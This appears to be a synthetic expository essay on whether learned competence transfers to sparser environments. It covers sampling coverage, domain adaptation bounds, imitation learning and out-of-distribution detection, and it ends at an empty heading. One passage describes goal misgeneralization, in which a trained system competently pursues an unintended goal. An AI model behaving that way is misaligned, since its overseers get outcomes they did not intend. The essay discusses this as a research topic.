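# Whether Competence Learned in Rich Environments Transfers Safely to Sparse, Unfamiliar Ones

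## What it means for a simpler environment to be covered by training

Generalization is the ability of a trained system to work in conditions that differ from its training. Developers rely on it when a robot trained in simulated rooms works in real ones, or when a language model answers questions that appear nowhere in its training text. Most tests of generalization make the new conditions harder than the old, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) observe of game-playing systems in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Simpler conditions cause less worry because an empty room or a quiet road looks like part of what the system already handles.

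The strongest argument for that attitude is that removing things from a familiar environment leaves a system nothing new to learn. If a system copes well in crowded, varied surroundings and most of what they contain is taken away, it has already handled everything that is left many times, usually with more going on around it. By the same reasoning, someone who can drive through a city at rush hour can drive across an empty car park.

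Even if every part of a simpler environment appeared in training, removing something creates a new arrangement, and the agent may have relied on what was removed. In the video game Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, and Blüml and colleagues describe earlier findings that trained agents relied on that paddle's position when returning the ball. When the opponent is hidden, the agents play worse, even though there is less on the screen to deal with.

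### Four meanings of "simpler"

An environment can be simpler because it has fewer objects, fewer features to sense, or fewer threats or demands, or because a human would find it easier. A rich environment has many objects, features, threats or demands, and a sparse one has few, but the same environment can be rich in one respect and sparse in another.

Robot navigation shows how fewer objects can lead to worse behaviour. In *Toward Agile Maneuvers in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2020), Xiao, Liu and colleagues had a robot drive at random in a completely open area. Software then added imaginary obstacles around each recorded path, so tightly that the robot could have taken no other path. A controller trained on this data learned to squeeze through narrow gaps, and on a real robot it outperformed three other navigation systems. The software also added the tightest possible imaginary obstacles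 while the robot was in use. According to the follow-up paper, *Agile Robot Navigation through Hallucinated Learning and Sober Deployment* (2020), this made the planner needlessly cautious and unable to adapt to some ordinary situations, including real open space.

An environment can have few objects but many visual features, like a bare room with patterned wallpaper, or many objects but few features, like a warehouse stacked with identical white boxes. The difference matters most for a machine that uses visual odometry, estimating its own motion by tracking surface features from one camera image to the next. Smooth sand has no obstacles to hit, but it also has very little to track, which makes the machine's position harder to estimate.

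An environment can become simpler when its threats and demands fall while everything else stays the same. Blüml and colleagues altered Atari games in this way. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars, which made the task trivial without changing the number of objects. They tested 15 games with one alteration each, and recruited more than 120 people who practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes before trying the altered version. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. The trained agents' scores mostly fell, and even IMPALA, the algorithm that held up best among those working from raw pixels, lost more than half its performance on ten of the games. Not every alteration purely simplified the game, and each agent had trained on a single fixed game, so the study is better evidence about simplification than about what rich, varied training can achieve.

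Ease for a human is the loosest of the four senses and probably the one people use most. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared people with 18 language models on short questions that need no expertise. People did best on questions about images (84% correct) and worst on arithmetic and symbol manipulation (76%). The models did worst on images (83%) and best on arithmetic and symbol manipulation (98%). The two groups answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 narrower task types, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so types easier for people tended to be harder for models.

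That figure should be discounted somewhat, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, a filter that favours disagreement. Even so, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the final set correctly on a single try. The results of *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about images, are less stark. Of 518 items that at least 85% of participants in one viewing condition got right, all eleven strong models solved 261, and only two were missed by nine or more models. Ease for humans is therefore some evidence of ease for models, but poor evidence about any particular item.

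### Support and coverage

The training distribution describes how likely each situation is to occur during training. The target environment is where people use the system afterwards. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to whole environments. A random seed or a list of settings determines each game level or simulated room, and developers train on one distribution of seeds or settings and test on the same distribution or a different one. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations met in training and those met in use.

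The support of the training distribution is the set of situations that have any chance of appearing in training. A covered situation must also appear often enough that low training error guarantees low error there. People who assume that competence transfers to simpler environments usually show that the target environment is in the support, then treat it as covered.

A simulator may be able to generate an empty room but almost never do so in training. Suppose it builds rooms as grids of 10 by 10 cells and puts an obstacle in each cell with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The average room has 20 obstacles, and about 97% of rooms have between 12 and 28. A room is empty only if all 100 cells are clear, which has a probability of 0.8 to the power 100, or about 2 in 10 billion. A developer who generated 100 million training rooms would expect 0.02 empty ones, which in practice means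 none.

The size of the room makes all the difference:

| Room | Chance that it is empty | Expected empty rooms in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.13 | 13 million |
| 5 by 5 | 0.0038 | 380,000 |
| 8 by 8 | 0.0000006 | 63 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.0000000002 | 0.02 |

The empty room is also the single most probable layout. Each cell is more likely to be clear than blocked, so any particular arrangement of 20 obstacles is about a trillion times less likely than the empty room. But there are about 500 billion billion such arrangements and only one empty room, so nearly all of the probability lies with cluttered rooms. A random generator therefore almost never produces the empty room, even though it seems like the basic case that the others build on.

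A system that fails in every empty room and succeeds in every other would have an error rate of 2 in 10 billion over the training distribution, and would almost certainly get a perfect score on a test of a million fresh rooms from the same simulator. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) proves that, if the right answers stay the same, error in the target environment is at most *w* times error in training, where *w* is the largest ratio of a situation's probability in the target to its probability in training. When the target is the empty room alone, *w* is about 5 billion, so even a training error of one in a million is compatible with failing every time.

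Statisticians draw the same distinction when they compare treated with untreated patients. They need every kind of patient to have some chance of being in either group, a condition they call overlap. Strict overlap also requires that this chance never drop below a fixed minimum. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that strict overlap becomes more demanding as researchers record more details about each patient. With enough details, the two groups must have nearly the same average for each one, unless the details are strongly correlated with one another.

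Correlation also makes empty rooms more common. If the simulator first chooses a clutter level for each room, uniformly between 0 and 0.4, and then fills the cells at that level, the average room still has 20 obstacles, but about one room in 40 is now empty, or 2.5 million in a hundred million. Two simulators with the same average clutter and the same support can therefore differ by a factor of about a hundred million in how often they produce an empty room, even though the training in both could be described as "varied".

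*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) includes a navigation test on a layout named Four Rooms, which the random generator could produce but is unlikely to. A broader version of this problem is called subpopulation shift, which *Change is Hard* (2023) defines as a change in the proportions of subgroups between training and use. A group that was rare in training can become common in use without any new kind of case appearing, and a high average score may have hidden poor results on that group.

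If training doesn't cover an environment, good performance there isn't guaranteed, but it is still possible. The hundred million rooms from the first simulator would include roughly 1,900 with five obstacles or fewer, and a system might extend what it learned from those. A system that learned something like "head for the door and go round whatever is in the way" will have no trouble in the empty room, but one that learned to steer from one obstacle's edge to the next will have nothing to steer by. Both systems could have the same training error, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

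### What can fail, and what "safely" adds

A robot that does badly in an empty room may have misjudged where it is because its camera had nothing to track. Or it may perceive the room accurately but hesitate because it has no practised response to open floor. Or it may cross the floor quickly and confidently to the wrong place. These failures need different repairs, so it helps to ask separately whether a system perceives its surroundings correctly, stays capable, and still pursues the intended goal.

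In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralization. In a capability failure, the system acts incompetently in the new environment. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues an unintended goal there, like a game agent that keeps collecting keys when it has no more boxes to open. They argue that the distinction matters in practice because the same improvement can reduce capability failures and make a misgeneralized goal more harmful. If a system plans with one learned part that predicts the results of each action and another that scores those results, better predictions will probably reduce capability failures. But if the scoring is biased, better predictions also make the system more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

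Kirk and colleagues point out that when the test conditions are easier than the training conditions, equal scores in both do not imply perfect generalization. A robot that reaches the door nine times in ten in both cluttered training rooms and empty test rooms has lost some of its competence in the empty ones, even though its score is the same.

Safe transfer requires more than a good success rate. The system or someone watching it must also notice errors in time, and the situation must allow recovery. An older game experiment suggests that errors can go unnoticed. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on Amidar, in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. When they started it on a board with one line already filled, slightly nearer to completion than usual, it earned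 about a tenth of its normal reward. In ordinary play, the agent's forecasts of its own future score were too high about as often as they were too low. In unfamiliar positions they were consistently too high, so an alarm set to go off when the forecast dropped would have been no use.

Current language models have a related weakness. Kelly and colleagues had another model review the wrong answers in their test, and it found an expression of doubt or an alternative answer in only about a fifth of them. The researchers did not label the correct answers in the same way, so it is unclear whether expressed doubt is a useful warning.

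Mistakes are easier to recover from in a sparse environment, because with fewer things to hit, they do less damage and leave more time for correction. But they are harder to notice, because there are fewer features in view to check against. Recovery also depends on the machine. A rover that has lost track of its position can stop and wait for instructions, which a helicopter in the air cannot do.

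### Learned and engineered competence

The competence discussed so far is learned, meaning that training adjusts a network until it performs well and nobody writes down the rule it follows. Ngo and colleagues describe current neural networks as effectively black boxes, which people cannot formally verify to behave as intended. Coverage matters so much because confidence in such a system comes largely from how it performed in the situations that training and testing happened to include.

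Engineered competence comes from rules that people wrote. A programmer who writes software to estimate motion from camera images knows that the method needs visible texture, and can ask before departure whether the destination has any. The team can therefore state an operating envelope, the conditions in which it has designed and tested the system to work. Hand-written software still fails outside its envelope, and sometimes it fails in conditions the team thought were inside. Xiao and colleagues began their robot work because classical navigation methods break down in very tight spaces.

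NASA's Mars vehicles ran mostly on hand-written software, so their record is little evidence of what a neural network learns from cluttered training rooms. Goal misgeneralization in the sense above hardly arises for them either, since people specified their goals directly. The other questions still apply, because engineers had to use evidence of competence on one kind of terrain to decide how far to trust a vehicle on another, which nobody had seen up close and which was sometimes much barer. Flat sand also looked to them like the easy part of the route, and nobody could go and retrieve the vehicle.

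## What domain adaptation bounds say about a sparser target

Learning theory has an exact version of the rover engineers' problem, called domain adaptation. A developer trains a model in one environment, where the right answers are available, and then uses it in another, the target, where they are not. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard result, an upper bound on how often the model can be wrong in the target environment. For a sparser target, which in this section means one with fewer visual features, that bound can be as high as 100%.

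### What the bound contains

The bound applies to models that answer yes or no and belong to some fixed class, such as all rules that compare a measurement with a threshold. It reads:

target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ

Source error is a model's share of wrong answers on the training distribution, and target error is its share in the target environment. *d* stands for the HΔH-divergence, where H is the class of models and Δ refers to disagreement between two of them. Two models may disagree at one rate in training and another in the target. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair in H, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H achieves.

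The bound can be proved by comparing the trained model with the joint model, which is the model with the lowest total error across the two environments. In the target, the trained model can be wrong only where the joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree in the target at most ½*d* more often than in training, and in training they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The trained model's target error is therefore at most its source error plus ½*d* plus λ, where λ is the sum of the joint model's errors in the two environments.

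Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled examples. They pool examples from both environments and train a classifier to guess which environment each one came from. Half the divergence is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the training and target examples. A perfect classifier gives a half-divergence of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A classifier that misclassifies 40% of each set gives 0.2, so even two environments that are hard to tell apart add 20 percentage points to the ceiling.

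This estimate tends to understate how much the environments differ. Finding the best possible classifier is computationally intractable for most classes of model, and a worse one makes the environments look more alike than they are. Ben-David and colleagues note that their own estimate from a linear classifier is a lower limit on the divergence, whereas the bound needs an upper limit.

λ is harder, because it includes the joint model's error in the target, and nobody can count errors there without the right answers. Developers who had enough target answers to estimate λ accurately would not need to carry a model over from somewhere else. In their experiments, which classified product reviews as favourable or unfavourable, Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible. They reasoned that one classifier, with weight on positive and negative words, should work for any product. That is plausible,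 but it rests on knowledge of how people write reviews, and the bound has no way to supply such knowledge.

### Two rules that agree on all the training data

Suppose a machine scores the texture of the surface below it from 0 to 1, and a learned rule uses that score to decide whether to accept the position estimate from the machine's camera. In training, texture ranges from 0.2 to 1 and every estimate is sound. In the target environment, it ranges from 0 to 0.1, as it might over the featureless sand that the Mars helicopter Ingenuity later flew over. The rule comes from a class of threshold rules, each of which accepts an estimate when the texture is at or above some value.

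A rule with its threshold at 0 accepts everything. A rule with its threshold at 0.15 accepts everything in training and rejects everything in the target, so the two rules agree on every training example and disagree on every target example. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.15 and the learner returns 0. The learned rule's source error is 0, and λ is also 0 because the correct rule makes no mistakes in either environment. But the learned rule's target error is 100%, because every estimate in the target is unsound and it accepts them all.

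The bound allows this outcome. The two rules agree everywhere on the training distribution and nowhere on the target, so half the divergence is 1 and the ceiling on target error is 0 + 1 + 0, or 100%. No valid formula using the same three quantities could give a lower ceiling for these values, because the error here reaches 100%.

Any threshold from 0 to 0.2 fits the training data perfectly, so the learner may return a bad rule even though a small λ guarantees that the class contains a good one. A million more examples between 0.2 and 1 would not narrow that range, but one labelled reading from the target could. For example, an unsound estimate at a texture of 0.05 would rule out the threshold at 0.

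### When the target is a slice of training

The texture example is harsh on the idea that sparser means easier, because training never includes the target at all. The idea has its best case when the target is a slice of the training distribution, with the same situations in the same proportions, the same right answers, and everything else gone. If the slice has a share α of the training probability, errors inside it contribute α times the target error to the source error. Therefore:

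target error ≤ source error / α

This bound needs neither the divergence nor λ. If the source error is 1% and the target is a slice making up 20% of the source distribution, the target error is at most 5%. If the slice is only 0.5%, the bound is 200%, which guarantees nothing. The empty room in the previous section is a far smaller slice.

| Share of training (α) | Ceiling on target error if source error is 1% | Error-free random tests needed to show target error below 5% |
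|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 300 |
| 5% | 20% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 100% | 6,000 |
| 0.5% | none | 12,000 |

The last column uses 95% confidence. In every row, about 60 of the random tests fall inside the slice, and 60 error-free tests inside the slice would be enough by themselves. A developer who can identify the slice in advance should therefore test it directly.

The target domain is often a small slice of the source. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) mentions spam filters that are first trained on data from many people and then serve a single user. If 200 people contribute equally, each supplies 0.5% of the data, so a filter with an overall error of 1% could misclassify every message for two of them.

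The same bound follows from importance weights, the ratios of target to training probability from the previous section. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) gives an identity in which target error equals the average, over the training distribution, of each error multiplied by its weight. Every weight is 1/α inside the slice and 0 outside it, so the result from Pagnoni and colleagues becomes the formula above. In the texture example, the weights do not exist because the target textures have zero probability in training.

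Developers can also apply the weights during training, so that the learner concentrates on examples that resemble the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, describe a case where this determines whether the learner succeeds on the target. With one choice of numbers, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the right answer is yes everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is no. The available rules answer yes below a threshold and no above it. The best threshold for training is 0.97, which is wrong only about the top 1% of inputs. If the target is that top 1%, then source error is 1%, α is 1%, and target error is 100%, the maximum the formula allows.

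This failure has a different cause from the one in the texture example. The training data included the right answers for the slice, but no rule in the class could fit them along with everything else, so the learner got the rarest part wrong. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, which gets the whole target right but leaves a 2% error in training. A more flexible class of models could have fit all the data.

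Reweighting can also do harm. In a companion example, the only difference is that the right answer in the target is now no. The reweighted learner is then wrong about the whole target, which the ordinary learner gets right. The labelled training data and the unlabelled target data are identical in both examples, so the learner cannot tell which case it is in. Reweighting also leaves little data to learn from. If the slice is 0.5% of 10,000 training examples, only about 50 carry any weight.

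### The impossibility theorems

The bound describes a learner that only minimises its training error. A more sophisticated learner might also use unlabelled examples from the target to adapt. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* examines when any such method can have a guarantee under three assumptions: that the divergence is small, that λ is small, and that the right answer for a given input is the same in both environments (covariate shift).

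One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee a low target error. In the texture example, suppose the correct threshold is either 0 or 0.15. Both thresholds produce the same training data, the same unlabelled target data and a λ of 0, but they give opposite answers for every target reading. Whatever rule the learner returns, its target errors under the two thresholds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A cautious learner that rejects all unfamiliar textures gets every target reading right if the threshold is 0.15 and every one wrong if it is 0. The theorem proves that, for a broad range of model classes and any amount of data, every learner has some set of correct answers under which its target error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

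Another theorem shows that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough either. For example, a new camera's electronic noise might register as texture. Target readings then spread from 0.2 to 1, as in training, but every position estimate is unsound. The divergence is 0, and a rule with no source error can still have a target error of 100%. Here λ is 100%, because any threshold that lowers the error in one environment raises it by the same amount in the other.

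This example can satisfy the covariate shift assumption even though nearly identical texture scores have different right answers. The theorem's construction interleaves the two sets of readings so finely that no exact value occurs in both and no simple rule can separate them. The assumption then holds but has no practical content. Ben-David and colleagues argue that real data are often like this, because detailed inputs such as photographs hardly ever repeat exactly.

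A small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient for transfer, with or without covariate shift. The theorems undermine the common argument that competence will transfer to a sparser target because the physics has not changed and the correct rule is simple, since both conditions also held in the texture example.

Even a modest number of labelled target examples can change which data a learner should use. For linear classifiers with 1,600 word features and a training set fairly distant from the target, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that, under their bound, it is best to ignore the original training data, however much there is, once about 3,130 labelled target examples are available.

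### Why a high ceiling does not predict failure

An upper bound of 100% is compatible with a target error of zero, because the bound describes the worst rule the learner might return, and learners do not usually return that rule. If the learner in the texture example had returned a threshold of 0.12, it would have made no mistakes in the target, and the bound would have been the same. If it had picked evenly at random among the thresholds that fit the training data, and target readings were spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, its average target error would have been 25%.

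The bound was also loose in the experiments on product reviews. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews of other products and tested them on clothing reviews. When the training reviews were about books or DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. They say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. Its curves still had a similar shape to the measured error curves, and more distant products led to more errors. The estimated distance was therefore more useful for comparing training sets than for predicting an error rate.

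The divergence also depends on the class of models. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two intermingled sets of points that a linear classifier cannot separate but a more flexible one can, so the divergence between the same two environments is very different for the two classes. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the trade-off: a richer class tends to lower λ and raise the divergence. Almost any modern neural network can learn to distinguish a bare surface from a textured one, so half the divergence will be close to 1 for nearly every visibly sparser target, whether the change is harmless or disastrous.

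The bound is therefore too loose to predict error in the target, as the objection holds. But that looseness is no reason for confidence, because the errors in the failures above are as large as the bound allows and nothing in the training data rules them out. Confidence has to come from labelled tests in the target or from knowledge of how the right answer depends on the input. For example, an engineer who knows that visual odometry needs texture would choose the highest threshold that fits, even without seeing any target examples.

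### Newer bounds

Researchers have proposed many refinements, but most still contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. This is true of 16 of the 24 entries in a table of bounds in the survey by Redko and colleagues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still starts its account from the 2010 bound. It also warns about a popular remedy, training a network so that its internal representations of the two environments look alike. This can reduce the measured divergence, but it cannot provide right answers for situations about which the training data contain no information.

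*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) addresses cases where a classifier fails despite a low divergence, for instance because the proportions of the classes have changed. It compares inputs and answers together instead of inputs alone. This would catch the noisy camera, but a developer needs answers from the target to make the comparison, which is the same difficulty as with λ.

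Other methods estimate a particular model's target error from unlabelled target examples. *ODD* (2025) also accounts for how much the two environments overlap, and it reports how often the true error exceeded its estimated limit. Such methods address the main weakness of the older bounds, which is that they cover every model in a class at once. The newer methods have the least information to use when the environments do not overlap, as in the texture example.

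Much recent theory concerns training in many environments, which is closer to the usual argument for rich, varied training. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) proved a bound on error in an environment absent from training. Provided the right answers stay the same, this error is at most a weighted average of the errors in the training environments, plus the largest divergence between any two training environments, plus the divergence between the new environment and the nearest mixture of the training environments. More diverse training makes it more likely that some mixture resembles the new environment, and they present this as a reason to collect diverse data.

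The kind of diversity matters, though. If one training environment has textures from 0.2 to 0.6 and another from 0.6 to 1, every mixture of the two still gives zero probability to anything below 0.2. Ten more environments in the same range would not bring any mixture closer to the sparse target, but a single environment of bare sand would let a mixture come close to it. Diversity also tends to increase one term in this bound, the largest divergence between training environments, unless the network's representations hide the differences. Zhao and colleagues have a related bound that depends on the model's error in its worst training environment, and they found in experiments that adding environments does not always help.

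*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) introduces the domain shattering dimension, which determines how many environments a developer needs to sample. If all the environments are similar, one is enough. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) gives a tighter bound when the data vary little, and shows that performance improves as both the number of environments and the number of examples from each grow. But its guarantee takes one quantity, λ\*, as given.

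*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) obtains tighter bounds for models whose error is stable in a defined sense. The bounds still include a separate term for the difference between the training and target environments, which the paper calls a central challenge. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) bounds how much replacing one training environment can change its measure of model complexity. This bound shrinks proportionally as the number of environments grows.

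### When mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

All of these bounds treat the target environment as fixed. But a robot's actions partly determine what it encounters next, so a single mistake can lead it into situations it didn't train on. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem for systems that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can grow with *T*²ε, compared with *T*ε if mistakes were independent.

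A learner with an error rate of 0.1% on a task of 100 steps would average 0.1 mistakes per run if its mistakes were independent, while the quadratic ceiling is 10. If the learner instead gets every step after its first mistake wrong, because the expert never got lost and the recordings contain no examples of recovery, the average is about 4.9, nearly fifty times the independent figure. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite examples showing that quadratic growth occurs.

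They also show that growth is only linear when the learner has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself and the expert can recover from any one mistake within a few steps. Their algorithm, DAgger, works towards the first condition by repeatedly letting the learner act, having the expert label each situation with the right action, and adding those labels to the training data. The second condition depends on the environment, and sparseness can affect it either way. Open ground has little to collide with, but it also lacks walls that would stop a robot from drifting further off course.

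Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that the quadratic figure is too pessimistic for a common training method. A learner that maximises the probability it assigns to the expert's actions ends up matching entire runs, not just individual steps. Its total loss then grows at most linearly with run length, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the model can represent the expert and uses the same parameters at every step. In tests with a simulated walking robot, performance relative to the expert did not worsen as runs lengthened from 50 steps to 500. These tests used the same environment as the expert's recordings, so they show that compounding errors are avoidable there but not whether they are avoidable in a sparser environment.

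Errors can be much worse in physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions can take any value in a range, as steering angles can, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away without intervention. The result covers every smooth, deterministic controller that learns only from the expert's recordings. As in the impossibility theorems, the proof uses two systems that fit the recordings equally well, and whatever controller the learner chooses will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of a system designed to be difficult, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned controllers.

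In the same simulation, controllers that chose actions partly at random, using a diffusion policy, did better than simple copying, and committing to several actions at a time improved them further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports committing to several actions at a time, along with making deliberately exploratory recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that simple copying works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's path. Recording one flawless drive through each of a thousand different rooms might provide very little of that spread.

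Recordings alone are not enough when the learner cannot match the expert everywhere, for example because its sensors pick up less than the expert's eyes do. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a learner is bound to make some mistakes and has to interact with the environment to learn how to deal with them.

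## Image and speech models given almost empty inputs

The bounds in the previous section rarely establish whether a system will work on a sparser target, so developers often want an alarm as well. The alarm scores how closely each input resembles the training data and stops the system when the resemblance is poor. In this section, sparse inputs are those with fewer features than the training data, such as a plain image or a recording without speech. One natural score is high for these inputs when it should be low. Speech recognisers fail on them differently, by writing sentences when the correct transcript is empty.

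### Why plain images get high scores

A generative image model learns the distribution of its training images, and several kinds can calculate a probability density for any new image. In 1994 the machine learning researcher Christopher Bishop suggested using these densities to flag unfamiliar images. He reasoned that an image unlike the training data should have a low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a generative model that computes densities exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The scores are in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value in the image, so lower scores mean more probable images.

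| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Training photographs | 3.386 |
| New photographs of the same kind | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap between new photographs and house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image. The model typically gave a house number a density about 2 to the power 3,300 times that of a new photograph of the kind it had trained on.

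Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. Averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. But the effect occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to the more varied photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by comparing the variance of the two collections. House numbers and photographs have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around those averages. If the two averages are equal, the difference in average log density is approximately:

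½ × curvature × (variance of the new images − variance of the training images)

The curvature is negative when the density peaks in the middle and falls off in every direction. The variance difference is also negative, because house numbers have lower variance than photographs, so the product is positive and house numbers score higher. Summed over all pixels, the variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for photographs. The researchers said that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the density of both collections, as expected from the formula. The derivation is a rough approximation for a simplified version of Glow.

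*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) proposed a broader explanation, that the density a model assigns to an image depends mostly on how simple the image is. The paper measured complexity by an image's file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log density was between −0.90 and −0.96.

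Two of their artificial collections help to separate the accounts. One contained images of a single random colour and the other contained random noise. Individual pixels range over the same values in both, so both have the same variance, which is higher than that of the photographs. The variance formula would therefore predict low densities for both. But a model called PixelCNN++ needed only 0.25 bits per dimension for the single-colour images and 8.22 for the noise, compared with 2.21 for new photographs. The density depends on how predictable each pixel is from its neighbours, which pixel-by-pixel variance does not measure.

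A high density can even be correct for an unfamiliar input. In the simulator with 10 by 10 rooms, an alarm based on each layout's probability would rate the empty room as the most normal, although a system trained there would probably never have seen one. Researchers describe this as a difference between probable inputs and typical ones.

### What this does to an alarm

AUROC, a common measure of alarms for unfamiliar inputs, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect alarm has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Serrà and colleagues found that Glow's density, used as an alarm, had an AUROC of 0.083 for house numbers and 0.024 for single-colour images, so it usually rated both as less alarming than familiar images. A blank image from a camera with its lens cap on would have passed this check more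 easily than an image of a familiar scene. Compressed file size alone had an AUROC of 0.077 for house numbers, so the trained network did little better than a file compressor.

Flagging inputs with unusually high densities as well as low ones fixes part of the problem. This raised the figure for house numbers to 0.845 but lowered it from 0.621 to 0.458 for pictures of celebrities' faces, because their densities are close to those of ordinary photographs.

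Serrà and colleagues instead subtracted the compressed size from the number of bits the model needed:

alarm score = −log₂ *p*(*x*) − *L*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the model's density for image *x*, *L*(*x*) is the compressed size, and both terms are in bits per dimension. If a general-purpose compressor can encode an image in fewer bits than the trained model can, the image probably isn't the kind the model trained on. This correction raised the score to 0.950 for house numbers and to 1.000 for single-colour images. But the score could depend heavily on the compressor. When a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing was used to detect handwritten digits, the corrected score was 0.997 with one compressor and 0.493 with another.

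### Detection of unfamiliar inputs in 2025 and 2026

Many recent detectors use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to an input, has the model remove it, and measures the error. Unfamiliar images should produce larger errors. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) show that this score can also be reversed, with smaller errors on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

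A simplified version of Javid and colleagues' argument uses training images that are each entirely black or entirely white. Under heavy noise the two are indistinguishable, so an ideal denoiser outputs mid-grey. This is wrong for every training image but right for a plain grey image, which never appeared in training. More generally, Javid and colleagues split the difference in average error between unfamiliar and familiar images into two parts. The first is a penalty for applying a denoiser to the wrong kind of image, which is never negative. The second is how much harder the unfamiliar images are to denoise inherently. If they are easier, this part is negative and can outweigh the penalty.

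Their remedy combines the denoising error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. In the example, a grey image lies midway between the two possibilities, so a slight change shifts the network's guess towards black or white, and the features respond strongly. The method requires no examples of unfamiliar images.

They compared detectors on 12 pairings of four image collections. The figures for density and for Serrà and colleagues' correction come from a diffusion model this time.

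| Training images and unfamiliar images | Density | Density corrected for complexity | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.558 | 0.552 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, faces | 0.484 | 0.466 | 0.544 |
| Average of all 12 pairings | 0.584 | 0.576 | 0.897 |

The complexity correction that worked well with Glow made no useful difference here. The best earlier method averaged 0.838, so detection has improved, and the original case of house numbers is close to solved. But a detector's performance on one pairing is still of little use for predicting its performance on another. DiffPath, a 2024 detector, scored a perfect 1.000 at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from faces when trained on faces, but 0.328 at telling faces from house numbers when trained on house numbers. None of the 12 pairings includes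 blank images.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also addresses the limits of a single score. It collects a range of statistics from denoisers at different noise levels to describe how an input differs from the training data, as well as whether it does. Both kinds of detector measure unfamiliarity, so a good one would flag an empty room even if the robot could cross it perfectly well.

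### Speech recognisers and silence

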